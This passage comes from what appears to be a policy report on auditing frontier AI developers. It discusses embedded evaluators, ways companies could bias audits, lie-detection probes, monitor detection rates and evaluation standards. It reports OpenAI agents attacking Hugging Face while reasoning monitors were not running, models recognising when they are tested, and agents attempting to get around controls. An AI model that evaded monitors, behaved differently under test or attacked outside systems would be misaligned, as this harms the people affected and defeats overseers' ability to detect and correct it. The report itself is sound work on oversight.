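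| When should they come? | When the developer chooses, on a schedule, after certain events, or unannounced | Stay continuously and investigate serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms should apply? | Access rights, security rules, independence and legal protection | Agree on all of these in advance |
| What should they publish? | Nothing, the fact of the review, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
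| Who should hear serious concerns? | Nobody in particular, a senior safety employee, the board, or a government body | The senior employee, then the board, with a government body as a later backstop |

The Hugging Face incident shows why evaluators should examine monitoring from the inside. OpenAI had reported that less than 0.1% of its internal agent traffic went unmonitored, but the monitors that read agents' reasoning were not running on the cybersecurity tests in which the attack began. An auditor could have confirmed the percentage and still missed this gap, which was the most dangerous one.

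Alignment can also change in ways that a test of the finished model does not reveal. During one stage of training, the rate at which OpenAI's o3 mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to more than 20%. An evaluator with access to versions saved during training can see such a change and look for its cause.

The case for continuous assessment is that developers keep changing their models, monitors and permissions, so the findings of a short visit soon go out of date. Evaluators who stay can also check whether a promised fix works. The paper draws a comparison with US nuclear plants, which each have at least two resident inspectors. But when the paper came out, nobody had tried continuous assessment at a frontier developer, so the recommendation rests more on comparisons and reasoning than on results.

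Evaluators who stay for years may become too close to the people they assess. The paper suggests rotating them, or having colleagues who work elsewhere review their findings. Rotation would be difficult now because few organisations have qualified staff and each new evaluator has to learn the company's systems from scratch.

If continuous assessment isn't possible, the timing of visits matters more. A developer that chooses the dates may invite evaluators when it expects a good result. A fixed schedule prevents that but gives the company time to tidy up. Reviews after particular events put the effort where it is most useful, but evaluators usually depend on the company to tell them about these events. Unannounced visits, which food and drug inspectors already use, give the best view of ordinary conditions, but they are the hardest to arrange at a company that has to vet visitors and prepare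 secure computers for them.

Developers reasonably worry that outside evaluators may overhear trade secrets unrelated to their work, and that some may later take jobs with competitors. The paper recommends company-owned computers, limits on taking notes away, and waiting periods before certain jobs. Senior US bank examiners, for example, may have to wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. With strict enough rules, evaluators could be less of a risk than employees, who may be free to move straight to a rival.

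Legal exposure is harder to remove. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach, and a court could also order a developer to hand over an evaluator's report. As long as assessments are voluntary, a developer that accepts this risk may end up worse off than one that refuses to host evaluators.

The paper found that METR's public account of its March review describes no formal route for unresolved concerns. Anthropic fixed one flaw within 24 hours of learning about it, so the lack of a procedure did no obvious harm in that case. A procedure matters more when a fix would be expensive or delay a release, and the employee in charge of safety may not have the authority to insist on the fix.

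### What the chief executives promised

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He promised an outside team ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessment staff. Sam Altman of OpenAI then also pledged employee-level access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed only general support.

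Amodei also proposed limits on redaction. The company could remove information that was security-sensitive, commercially sensitive, legally privileged, or confidential to someone else, but could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable. OpenAI had a broader right in the Hugging Face investigation, where it could redact anything non-public. But "commercially sensitive" can still cover a lot. Anthropic, for example, removed most of the key evidence from METR's public assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

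More than 100 researchers, practitioners and leaders of organisations responded to the pledges in an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to have full editorial control, do no other significant business with frontier developers, and take no payment that depends on the findings. They also want each company to host several evaluator organisations and let them publish their disagreements. This would make it harder for a company to rely on one agreeable evaluator.

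The companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence made a looser promise, to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could do that without letting them work inside the company.

### What the companies have set up since

Anthropic announced its first embedded team on 15 October. Six METR employees received workspace and company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

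One employee each from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks at OpenAI testing the company's monitoring of its own agents. METR reported on 22 October that the pair had found several new vulnerabilities. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four assessors.

| Assessor | Subject | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
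| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some published findings |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks on site |

OpenAI gives each assessor the resources that OpenAI thinks the evaluation needs, such as source code, training data or saved versions of a model. Altman had pledged broader, employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the promise, and Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. Goodfire's work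 may be useful, but it is hard to count as an audit because the findings are meant mainly for OpenAI's staff.

Apollo's terms are better in some respects than those of the summer investigation. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work as essential.

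The most unusual restriction is that Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Employees can be wrong, and an attestation makes OpenAI answerable for the statement. But candid remarks from staff are among the main things an auditor gains by working inside the company, and OpenAI decides whether to attest to them. If it refuses, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the audit's conclusions.

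## How a developer could bias the result

Even an on-site auditor works with a model the company trained, records it chose to keep, and questions it agreed to answer. A developer could use any of these to bias the result in its favor. Brundage and colleagues reserve the highest of their four audit grades for audits that can rule out significant deception by the company, and they consider the top two grades not yet feasible.

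Few proven cases of biased results involve AI. But car makers, a social network and banks have all produced flawed evidence about themselves, and between them the flaws arose at every stage an AI audit would have: before the query, while the two sides negotiate it, during the run, and when the company releases the answer.

### Gaps in the records

A developer decides what to log long before any audit. It may keep little because storage costs money and customers want privacy, or because a record of harm could help someone who sues it. An auditor cannot tell from the log which reason led the developer to keep so little.

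A large gap in the data can go unnoticed for years. Facebook used a research group called Social Science One to give academics data on how people viewed, clicked and shared links. In September 2021, Facebook announced that the American figures left out the roughly half of its US users whose political leaning it could not detect. Smith (2021), in *Facebook accidentally gave misinformation about misinformation to researchers*, reports that academics had relied on the data for two years and that some said they had lost months of work. One suspected Facebook of undermining the research on purpose. The company blamed "a technical error", according to ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data*.

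Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, found the gap by comparing the dataset with figures Facebook had published separately about its most popular posts. The check required little more than his time, but it was possible only because Facebook happened to publish overlapping figures.

An AI auditor can arrange such an overlap. For example, it could compare the number of conversations in the log with the number of requests the company billed for, since a company has good reason to count billed requests correctly. This would expose missing conversations from paying customers, but not missing details, such as whether a safety filter went off. A regulator would have to specify in advance which details the log must include, and recording them would reduce users' privacy because the company would keep more information about them.

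### Preparing for a known test

In 2006 Volkswagen's engineers began designing a diesel engine for the American market. They concluded that they could not meet the new limits on nitrogen oxides, a group of air pollutants, and still make a car that enough people would buy. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, they wrote software that detected the official test, which followed a published driving pattern, and turned down the emissions controls the rest of the time. On the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of them in the United States.

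A laboratory at West Virginia University exposed the difference by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. Its director, Dan Carder, compared the official procedure to "giving a student all the questions" before a test. According to WVU Magazine's *Double Exposure* (2016), the study cost $70,000, and the kind of portable measuring equipment it used was priced at $250,000. The team tested three cars, two of them Volkswagens, from two rental agencies and a private owner. The group that paid for the study had expected to show that diesel cars could be clean.

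The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) formally accused Volkswagen on 18 September 2015 and announced a week later that it would start screening for such software, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Until then, regulators had tested diesel passenger cars only in the laboratory.

An AI developer can get a misleading score without writing any special software, because training on the test questions is enough, and this can happen by accident. Suppose a model can really answer 60% of the questions on a test but has memorised the answers to 20% of them. Its score will be

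0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68

or 68%. Trask and colleagues cite research showing that this inflation grows with the amount of leaked material and with the size of the model, so frontier models may gain the most from a leak. An auditor can look for it by writing new questions of the same difficulty. With 500 old and 500 new questions, chance alone would produce a gap of 8 points less than 1% of the time. The cost is 500 new questions, which the auditor can use only until they leak too.

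A developer can also bias the result without seeing any test questions, by training on material that resembles them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website that produces a widely followed ranking by having people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The researchers fine-tuned a model on data mixtures containing different shares of conversations from the site. When that share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks.

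Auditors can reduce the advantage by changing the form of their tests as well as the questions, but this makes it harder to compare this year's model with last year's.

### Narrowing the question

A company can bias the result of an audit by limiting what it covers. OpenAI's agreement with the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, for instance, left out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. A company can have decent reasons for a limit, such as protecting privacy or letting a team get on with its work, but it may also know which areas would embarrass it and exclude them.

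The researchers knew that the Facebook dataset had a limit of this kind. It included only links shared publicly at least 100 times. Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022), in an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, compared it with data from Nielsen, a market research company. In Nielsen's data for December 2018, about 2.5% of the clicks on links from Facebook went to fake news. Among links that passed the 100-share threshold, the figure was 7%. In the original Facebook dataset, which had the threshold and also lacked half the users, it was 10%. The disclosed threshold therefore distorted the figure more than the mistaken omission of users did.

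Fake news links were more likely than others to be shared publicly, so the threshold removed a smaller share of them. An AI company's rule that hides small categories could have a similar effect if harmful conversations are more scattered across categories, or more concentrated in a few, than ordinary ones.

Allen and colleagues could measure the distortion because they had an independent sample. To get one for AI, an auditor would have to recruit volunteers to share their conversations, which is expensive and won't attract people who use a chatbot to plan a crime. A cheaper approach is to ask the company for one rough count from whatever the limit excludes. If the company refuses, the auditor can report the refusal and restrict its conclusion to the data it examined.

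### Submitting a special model

In spring 2025, Meta entered a version of its new Llama 4 model in Chatbot Arena that was customised to please human voters and differed from the version people could download. The site's operators said Meta should have made the customisation clearer (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). A high ranking brings publicity, so Meta had an obvious motive.

Whether Meta broke a rule is less clear. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the benchmark site did not expressly forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled its entry "Experimental". But Meta did not mention that the result did not apply to the model it was giving away.

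The site has since tightened its rules. The April 2026 version, described in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires a developer that wants an early public score to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. The score stays preliminary until the released model has collected enough new votes, and the site removes a model if the two versions turn out to differ.

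The written promise takes almost no effort and leaves a company less room to claim a misunderstanding. Collecting the new votes takes time, since a rating needs at least 1,000 votes to settle. Repeating the test would be a bigger problem for an auditor with secret questions, because the questions could leak each time. The auditor might instead use the technical checks for model substitution.

### Reporting a safer answer

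During the run, a company could return a different result from the one an honest computation would give. If its own software does the measuring, it could do this without inventing a number, because many small choices can all bias the result in the same direction.

Banks are a well-documented example. Regulators require them to fund part of their business with shareholders' money, called capital, and to use more of it for riskier business. Many banks estimate the risk with their own models, and a lower estimate saves them money by reducing the capital they need. *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) examined loans that several banks had made jointly and found that banks with less capital reported lower risk for the same loan. *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) found a similar pattern in trading. After a bank's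 capital fell, its trading losses exceeded its reported risk levels more often in the next quarter.

European supervisors look for such differences by giving banks the same hypothetical portfolios and comparing the risk they report. Real portfolios differ, so one bank may report less risk because it takes less. With identical portfolios, any difference must come from the bank's model, its data or how it followed the instructions. The European Banking Authority's *Results from the 2025 Market Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026) describes one such exercise, which includes a search for outliers.

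The exercise covered 43 banks in 13 jurisdictions. Their estimates of ordinary trading losses were close together, but their estimates for periods of market stress varied more, according to EBA (2026). Most of the deviations had an acceptable explanation. In a parallel exercise on a standardised method, seven banks face further review.

This comparison can expose a bank that differs from the others, but not an error that they all share. A bank could also be more careful with the hypothetical portfolio than with its own. Plosser and Santos avoided the second problem by using real loans, but few assets belong to several banks at once.

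With only a handful of frontier developers, an outlier would be hard to recognise. An AI regulator could instead send each company the same invented transcripts, some containing misbehaviour, for its monitoring software to label. Because the regulator would know the right labels, it could mark the answers without comparing companies. It would have to write new transcripts for each round. A good result would show that the monitor works, but not that the company runs it on all of its agents.

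### How much access exposes a swapped answer

A cruder form of tampering is to give the auditor the model's answer to a different question. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested how easily an auditor could detect this and perform two other audit tasks. For each task, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job. They varied how much of the model the probe could access, how many queries it received and its size, which represented the auditor's computing power.

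| | Fairness | Swapped answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the probe had to judge | How far the model's average predictions for two groups differ | Whether a reported answer belongs to the question asked | Whether a reply is a lie |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| How many queries the probe received | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | At most 1,400 for each model | Between 100 and 3,000 for each model |
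| Size of the probe, in parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | 1,200 to 30,000 |
| What helped most | More queries and a larger probe | Deeper access | Access to one internal layer |

A classifier here is a small model that answers yes or no. Its fairness gap is

Δ = |average of f(x) in group 1 − average of f(x) in group 0|

where f(x) is the model's prediction for a person with characteristics x. The predictions already contain everything in this formula, so seeing inside the model added little. Deeper access reduced the average error in the estimated gap by 0.01 to 0.03. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large.

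For the other two tasks, the researchers used a score called AUROC, which is the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen false answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

With only the yes-or-no answers, the probe scored about 0.50 on swapped answers, regardless of its size or the number of queries. For example, if a company's loan classifier answers "no" for an applicant but the company returns "yes", the auditor sees nothing strange, because "yes" is a possible answer for any applicant. To notice the swap, the auditor would need to know the model's true answer, which would require already having a good copy of the model.

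A model's internal layers retain more information about the input than its answer does. The first layer computes its numbers directly from the applicant's details, and each later layer keeps less of what the decision doesn't need. Numbers computed from one applicant's details will therefore fit another's poorly, and the mismatch is easiest to detect near the input. On average, the score rose by 0.08 when the probe was given the model's confidence in its answer. The last hidden layer added 0.06, the middle one almost nothing, and the first one 0.05. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and a larger probe rarely helped.

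Those gains bring the average score to about 0.69, which is far too low to accuse a company based on a single answer. A company could also report false internal values. Goyal and colleagues argue that values consistent across many layers are harder to fake than one answer, but an auditor would need a more capable probe and many samples to tell real values from false ones. If the company has committed to its weights in advance, rerunning the query is a more direct check.

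In the lie-detection tests, thirty times as many transcripts did not quite make up for having no internal access. The average score was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no internal access, and 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one internal layer. Mistral's model was an exception, because more transcripts could make up for the missing access. With both the layer and the 3,000 transcripts, the average score reached 0.98. Further layers added 0.01 or less each, and a probe 25 times as large added at most 0.035.

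The detectors were much less reliable on kinds of lies absent from their training data. With the most data and access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for one kind of lie it was close to chance on two of the models. More training data sometimes made this worse, probably because the probe learned features of the particular lies in its examples. Even if a developer and an auditor agree on generous access, the resulting detector could miss important lies that differ from its training examples.

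A model may also change its behaviour when it detects that it is being tested, which Goyal and colleagues mention as another reason to check audit evidence for manipulation.

### Why the result may not hold for frontier models

The evidence about swapped answers comes entirely from classifiers that take five numbers and return one of two answers. A language model returns text, and a reply to the wrong question would usually look out of place, so an auditor should be able to detect some swaps from the outputs alone, unlike in this experiment. The experiment did not test the more worrying case, in which a reply seems to fit the question but comes from another model or from the same model with different instructions.

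The probe also learned from about 1,050 other classifiers, for which the researchers knew which answers they had swapped. No auditor of a frontier model will have this advantage, because there are nowhere near that many frontier models. The four language models are closer to real products, but Goyal and colleagues used them only for lie detection. Their contour charts also show the best of 64 runs for each combination of resources, chosen by its score on the test data, so the charts make the auditor's methods look somewhat better than a typical run would.

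Internals helped because they carry more information about the question, and this probably applies to larger models too. The size of the benefit may be quite different, so a regulator should not use these numbers to set a required level of access.

### Publishing only the best result

After the run, a company can publish good results and withhold bad ones. Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 private versions of its models on Chatbot Arena in the month before it released Llama 4, and that Google tested 10 over three months. The site let developers withdraw versions without publishing their scores.

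Every score is partly luck, because it depends on which people vote and what they ask. If a developer tests N versions and keeps the highest score, the expected result is higher than for a single try:

E[max(s₁, s₂, …, s_N)] > E[s₁]

This holds even if all N versions are the same model. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 21 points either way. If those are 95% margins, luck alone would raise the score of the best of two identical copies by about 6 points on average, the best of 10 by about 16, and the best of 27 by about 21.

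LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two scores were within the expected noise, and that any developer could enter as many versions as the site had room for. LMArena is right about the noise, but the advantage comes from that noise, because a developer that may discard the lower score keeps the one that was higher by chance.

Singh and colleagues also entered two versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097. Part of that gap may be a real difference in quality, and a developer can fairly choose the better version if customers get that one. The site now collects new votes after release, which removes the effect of luck but keeps the real improvement.

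Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, which competes in the ranking. The paper is also inconsistent about the size of the effect in its simulations, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. The basic inequality does not depend on either figure.

The paper recommends publishing every score and limiting each developer to, for example, three private versions at a time. This would give developers less freedom to try out unfinished models. In an audit, the parties could register each run before it starts and publish at least the number of runs, which takes very little effort. They should do the same for audits that a company abandons, since leaving an audit without disclosing it has the same effect as withdrawing a score.

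### Telling error from gaming

The direction of an error is some evidence of its cause. The users missing from Facebook's data made fake news look more common than it was, which harmed the company's image, so deliberate deception seems unlikely. An auditor can learn more from several errors than from one. If honest errors were equally likely to help or hurt a company, the chance that all of seven errors would help it is less than 1%.

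A company's results can be biased in its favour even if nobody has lied. Staff usually recheck an alarming result but may put a pleasing one straight into the report, so the errors that remain tend to favour the company. The auditor should still correct these errors, and can ask the company to run the same checks on good results as on bad ones.

With enough data, an auditor can also test whether errors grow when a company has more to gain from them. There is no obvious reason for ordinary modelling mistakes to grow when a bank is short of capital, but Plosser and Santos found that banks' estimates varied with their capital, even after allowing for lasting differences between banks. An AI auditor has too few companies for such a study, but it could follow one company over time and see whether its labels become more lenient just before a release.

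A company's reaction to an error is often more informative than the error. Facebook apologised and invited Allen and colleagues to check their work against the corrected data. After the road study appeared, Volkswagen spent more than 18 months giving regulators test results and innocent-sounding explanations. It pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice for destroying documents.

### Penalties and whistleblowers

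A simple model of deterrence assumes that a company will not cheat if

p × F > G

where p is the chance of getting caught, F the penalty and G the gain from cheating. Volkswagen's American settlements and criminal fine came to about $20 billion, or roughly $34,000 per car. But at a 1% chance of detection, a $20 billion penalty amounts to an expected cost of only $200 million. The people who ran the scheme may well have thought their chances were that good, since the test was public and nobody was measuring emissions from diesel passenger cars on the road.

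An earlier case suggests that fines are not enough without measurement. In the late 1990s, US regulators found that six truck engine makers had used software that made their engines perform differently in the laboratory and on the road. The makers called it a misunderstanding. The EPA fined them $1 billion, but Volkswagen did something similar a decade later. The settlement also required the makers to study real-world pollution, and according to WVU Magazine, the portable equipment used to expose Volkswagen traces back to that work.

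Penalties deter better than technical checks when the deception is small or leaves no record. A random sample will probably miss a few falsified conversations, and no proof about a log can show why the company decided not to record something. A signed statement by a named executive addresses both problems, because the executive risks prosecution if the statement is false. In the Volkswagen case, prosecutors charged six executives and employees as well as the company.

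Technical checks are better than penalties at finding honest errors, which no penalty can deter, and at settling disputes where the rules are vague. Heavy penalties for every error could make audits worse, because companies would share less data and be slower to admit mistakes. A regulator could reserve severe penalties for lying and destroying records, and be lenient with companies that promptly report their own errors.

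The law also has to create a duty before a penalty can enforce it. Goyal and colleagues note that the attack on Hugging Face did not trigger mandatory reporting under California's SB 53, which defines reportable incidents narrowly.

Whistleblowers can raise the chance of detection without any access to the company's computers. If 20 employees know about a deception and each has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one will do so is

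1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

In practice, employees' decisions are not independent, because they share the same managers and fears. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Volkswagen employees argued about the software at a meeting while it was still in development, and in July 2012 engineers explained it to two senior managers, who encouraged them to keep hiding it. The department's account mentions no employee who alerted regulators before outsiders published the road tests in 2014.

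Legal protection and a safe way to report would make it easier for employees to come forward, although some reports will be mistaken and take up the auditor's time. A report can be useful even without proof. An auditor who hears that one team's transcripts are missing can look for those, which is much less work than sampling the whole log.

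## What has to be standardised before answers can be compared

Honest developers can also give misleading answers if they count different things. In an invented example, a regulator asks three developers how often their AI agents tried to get around a control last month. Developer A reports 120 flagged runs in 1,000,000, B reports none in 800,000, and C reports 10 in 500,000. A's reported rate is six times C's, and B seems to have no problem.

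The regulator then gives each company the same set of transcripts, some of which contain known attempts. A's monitor catches 60% of the attempts and C's catches 10%. B has no monitor for this behaviour.

| Developer (invented) | Flagged runs | Flagged per 10,000 | Share of attempts caught | Estimated attempts | Attempts per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 of 1,000,000 | 1.2 | 60% | 200 | 2 |
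| B | 0 of 800,000 | 0 | None | Unknown | Unknown |
| C | 10 of 500,000 | 0.2 | 10% | 100 | 2 |

A and C have the same true rate, and C looked better only because its monitor misses more cases. B's figure is zero because nobody looked, so a shared format needs separate entries for "none found" and "not checked".

False alarms matter as well. Let q be the share of runs that a monitor flags, d the share of real attempts it catches, and w the share of harmless runs it flags by mistake. The true rate r then satisfies

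q = d × r + w × (1 − r)

which gives

r = (q − w)/(d − w)

The table assumes that w is zero. If A's monitor wrongly flagged one harmless run in 10,000, about 100 of its 120 flags would be false, and A's true rate would be about 0.33 per 10,000 instead of 2.

A weak monitor also leaves the corrected figure very uncertain. If C's 10% comes from catching 10 of 100 known attempts, the share its monitor really catches could plausibly be between 5% and 18%. C's true rate could then be between about 1.1 and 4 per 10,000, and chance in the ten flags adds further uncertainty.

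It seems better for a regulator to let companies choose their own monitors and require them to report each monitor's measured performance with its counts. Making every company use the same monitor would avoid the correction, but it would also give them all the same blind spots.

### The terms a shared format has to define

The correction works only if the companies also agree on what a run is. Suppose A counts each task as one run, while C counts each log as a run and starts a new log whenever an agent restarts, so that it averages five logs per task. C's 500,000 runs then cover only 100,000 tasks, and its 100 estimated attempts come to 10 per 10,000 tasks, five times A's rate.

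Sentinel's common data model settles such questions for insurance claims. One for AI audits would have to settle at least these:

| Term | What the definition has to settle |
|---|---|
| Run | When it starts and ends, and whether restarts, retries and helper agents count separately |
| User | Whether this means a person, an account or a business customer with thousands of staff |
| Incident | How serious an event must be, and whether a failed attempt counts |
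| Flag | Which monitor or person raised it, under which rules, and whether anyone confirmed it |
| Model version | Which changes to the weights, instructions, filters or serving software create a new version |
| Tools and budget | What the model could use in a test, and its limits on time, text and number of attempts |
| Score | What counts as success, who or what judges it, and how to treat unfinished runs |

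"Incident" may be the hardest term to define. About 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, which could count as one incident or 700. A reporting format could record both the number of events and the number of runs involved. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list shared reporting of serious cyber incidents involving AI among their research priorities, but companies' reports cannot be comparable until they agree on what to report.

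Model names are also unreliable. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that appears in different sources as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4". Even an exact name may not be enough, because two cloud companies can run the same model with different numerical precision or input length limits. A fingerprint of the weights and a record of the serving software and settings would be more reliable.

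A model's safety score can depend as much on the scoring rules as on the model's behaviour. If an agent is supposed to send an email without revealing a secret but never sends the email, it has revealed nothing, but it has hardly shown that it can be trusted. In a test by the Singaporean and Korean AI safety institutes, one model met 222 safety criteria, failed 31 and never reached the relevant step for another 37. Its safety score is 87.7% if the 37 are left out, 89.3% if they count as passes and 76.6% if they count as failures. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) leaves them out and reports their number separately, so readers can apply another rule.

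The number of attempts can make an even larger difference. If a model solves a hacking task in 20% of attempts, its average score is 20%, but the chance that it succeeds at least once in ten independent attempts is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

The average is more useful to a customer who needs reliable work, and the second figure to an auditor who worries about an attacker with time to try again.

### How much test settings change a score

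In autumn 2024, government institutes from the United States, the UK and Singapore gave the same school mathematics test to the same open model, Llama 3.1 405B. They were trying out joint testing for what was then the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). The American institute measured 96.4% correct answers, the British 94.8% and the Singaporean 89.9%. All three first showed the model eight worked examples, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight.

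The teams compared their code and logs and found two causes: they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning, and their programs extracted the final answer from the text in different ways. After the correction, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, so more than 60% of the errors it had first recorded came from the test set-up, not the model.

The same institutes deliberately varied their prompts on a reading test. The model scored 73.3 with basic instructions, 77.5 when four examples were added, and 82.7 with detailed instructions and step-by-step reasoning. All three scores are valid, but a table that mixed them would be misleading, because the lowest shows what the model does with little help and the highest shows what it can do after someone has worked on the prompt.

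In the network's third exercise, many settings hardly affected the results. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams from the UK, the EU and Australia gave two open models two sets of hacking puzzles and changed one setting at a time. Rewording the prompt or removing one tool had no significant effect on the success rate. Doubling the limit on how much text a model could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, produced almost no extra successes.

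Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, was the only setting change that clearly reduced success, and only for one of the two models. The report is inconsistent about which one, naming one model in its analysis and the other in its recommendations. The choice of puzzle set affected success more than any setting did.

This is only partly reassuring, because the exercise covered just two models and the margins of error were wide. A stable score can also hide a large change in effort. When the testers removed the tool for running Python programs, the models found other ways to run them, but on one puzzle set token use rose about 13-fold for one model and 120-fold for the other. An auditor who wants to know how cheaply an attacker could use a model would need the token count as well as the score.

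Broken tests were a bigger problem than most settings. On one of the puzzle sets, 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's showed signs of a fault in the test environment, such as a missing file or an unresponsive service. In one puzzle, the instructions gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Two auditors could use identical settings and get matching scores that were both too low. They would find such faults only by reading the transcripts, so a standard should require testers to keep the transcripts.

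Automatic judges add another source of error. In a separate part of the exercise, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, two language models marked the agents' behaviour in nine languages. One disagreed with human markers on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23–41%, usually because the judges were more lenient. Disagreement seemed to be higher than in the network's second exercise. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes that exercise as a test of how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Using the same judge everywhere would remove one difference between companies, but the scores would still be wrong by an unknown amount unless people checked a sample.

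Audit results may not be comparable even when auditors agree on the tasks, the judge and the marking criteria. Singapore and Korea shared all three when they tested three models on 12 office tasks, but each institute built its own software. On the six tasks that Singapore designed, one model was fully correct and safe in 58.3% of runs with Singapore's software and 35.0% with Korea's. With 60 runs on each side, chance would produce a gap this large only about 1% of the time.

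However, that gap was the largest in six such comparisons, and in the other five the two institutes' figures differed by less than 5 percentage points. Independent teams can evidently reproduce each other's results, but not every time. Singapore stopped its agents after 60 steps and Korea after 150 messages, a difference that would be hard to correct for afterwards because a step can contain any number of messages.

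Readers of published results usually can't check for such differences. Reuel and colleagues collected about 102,000 public test results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and measure lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. Results from tests of agents always omitted the limits on the agent. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same model and test, the developer's entries included none of the basic details, and the outsider's included an average of 16.6%.

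When several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Some of those gaps may be due to chance, because the threshold does not depend on the number of questions or runs behind each score.

### What exists at the end of 2026

Several projects already standardise parts of a test. The UK's AI Security Institute offers Inspect, free software that runs tests and logs the prompts, answers, scores and settings in a common format. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) provides a single layout for results from Inspect and other software, and a public collection of them. OpenEval has a competing layout, organised by individual test question. Evaluation Cards use the *Every Eval Ever* collection to show readers what a published result leaves out.

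These layouts are still changing. According to the EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary*, reviewers of Every Eval Ever were unsure whether two tests of one model with different settings should share an identifier. The answer determines whether a program would treat them as one result or two.

Governments have mostly produced advice. The institutes' network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), published its first good-practice guide in July 2026. The guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026), tells testers to keep full logs, including those of any automatic judge, and to record the exact model version, provider, test code and settings. It builds on a draft guide to automated benchmark tests that NIST (2026) had released for public comment by February.

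The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to be reproducible, with results shown to be valid both within the test and outside it, but it does not specify a file format. The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two bodies that write formal European standards, for standards on the AI Act's "high-risk" systems, such as software for hiring. Their work is therefore not aimed mainly at frontier models.

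| Project | What it standardises | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Logs of individual test runs | Which test to run, and with which settings |
| Every Eval Ever and OpenEval | The layout of test results | Whether the test was a good one |
| Evaluation Cards | How to show missing details and conflicting scores | Any pass mark |
| Audit cards | A description of an evaluation's context, such as who did it and with what access | The data from each run |
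| MLCommons' AILuminate | Prompts and scoring for a chatbot safety test | What agents do inside a company |
| The network's guide | Good practice for automated tests of ability | Tests of agents, safeguards and tendencies |
| NIST's draft | Good practice for automated benchmark tests | Companies' own usage records |
| EU Code of Practice | Goals for the quality of evaluations | The format and settings |

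All of these concern tests or test reports. Two companies using any of them could still define a user, a flag or an incident differently in their records, so the regulator in the invented example would have to write those definitions itself.

### What conversion would cost

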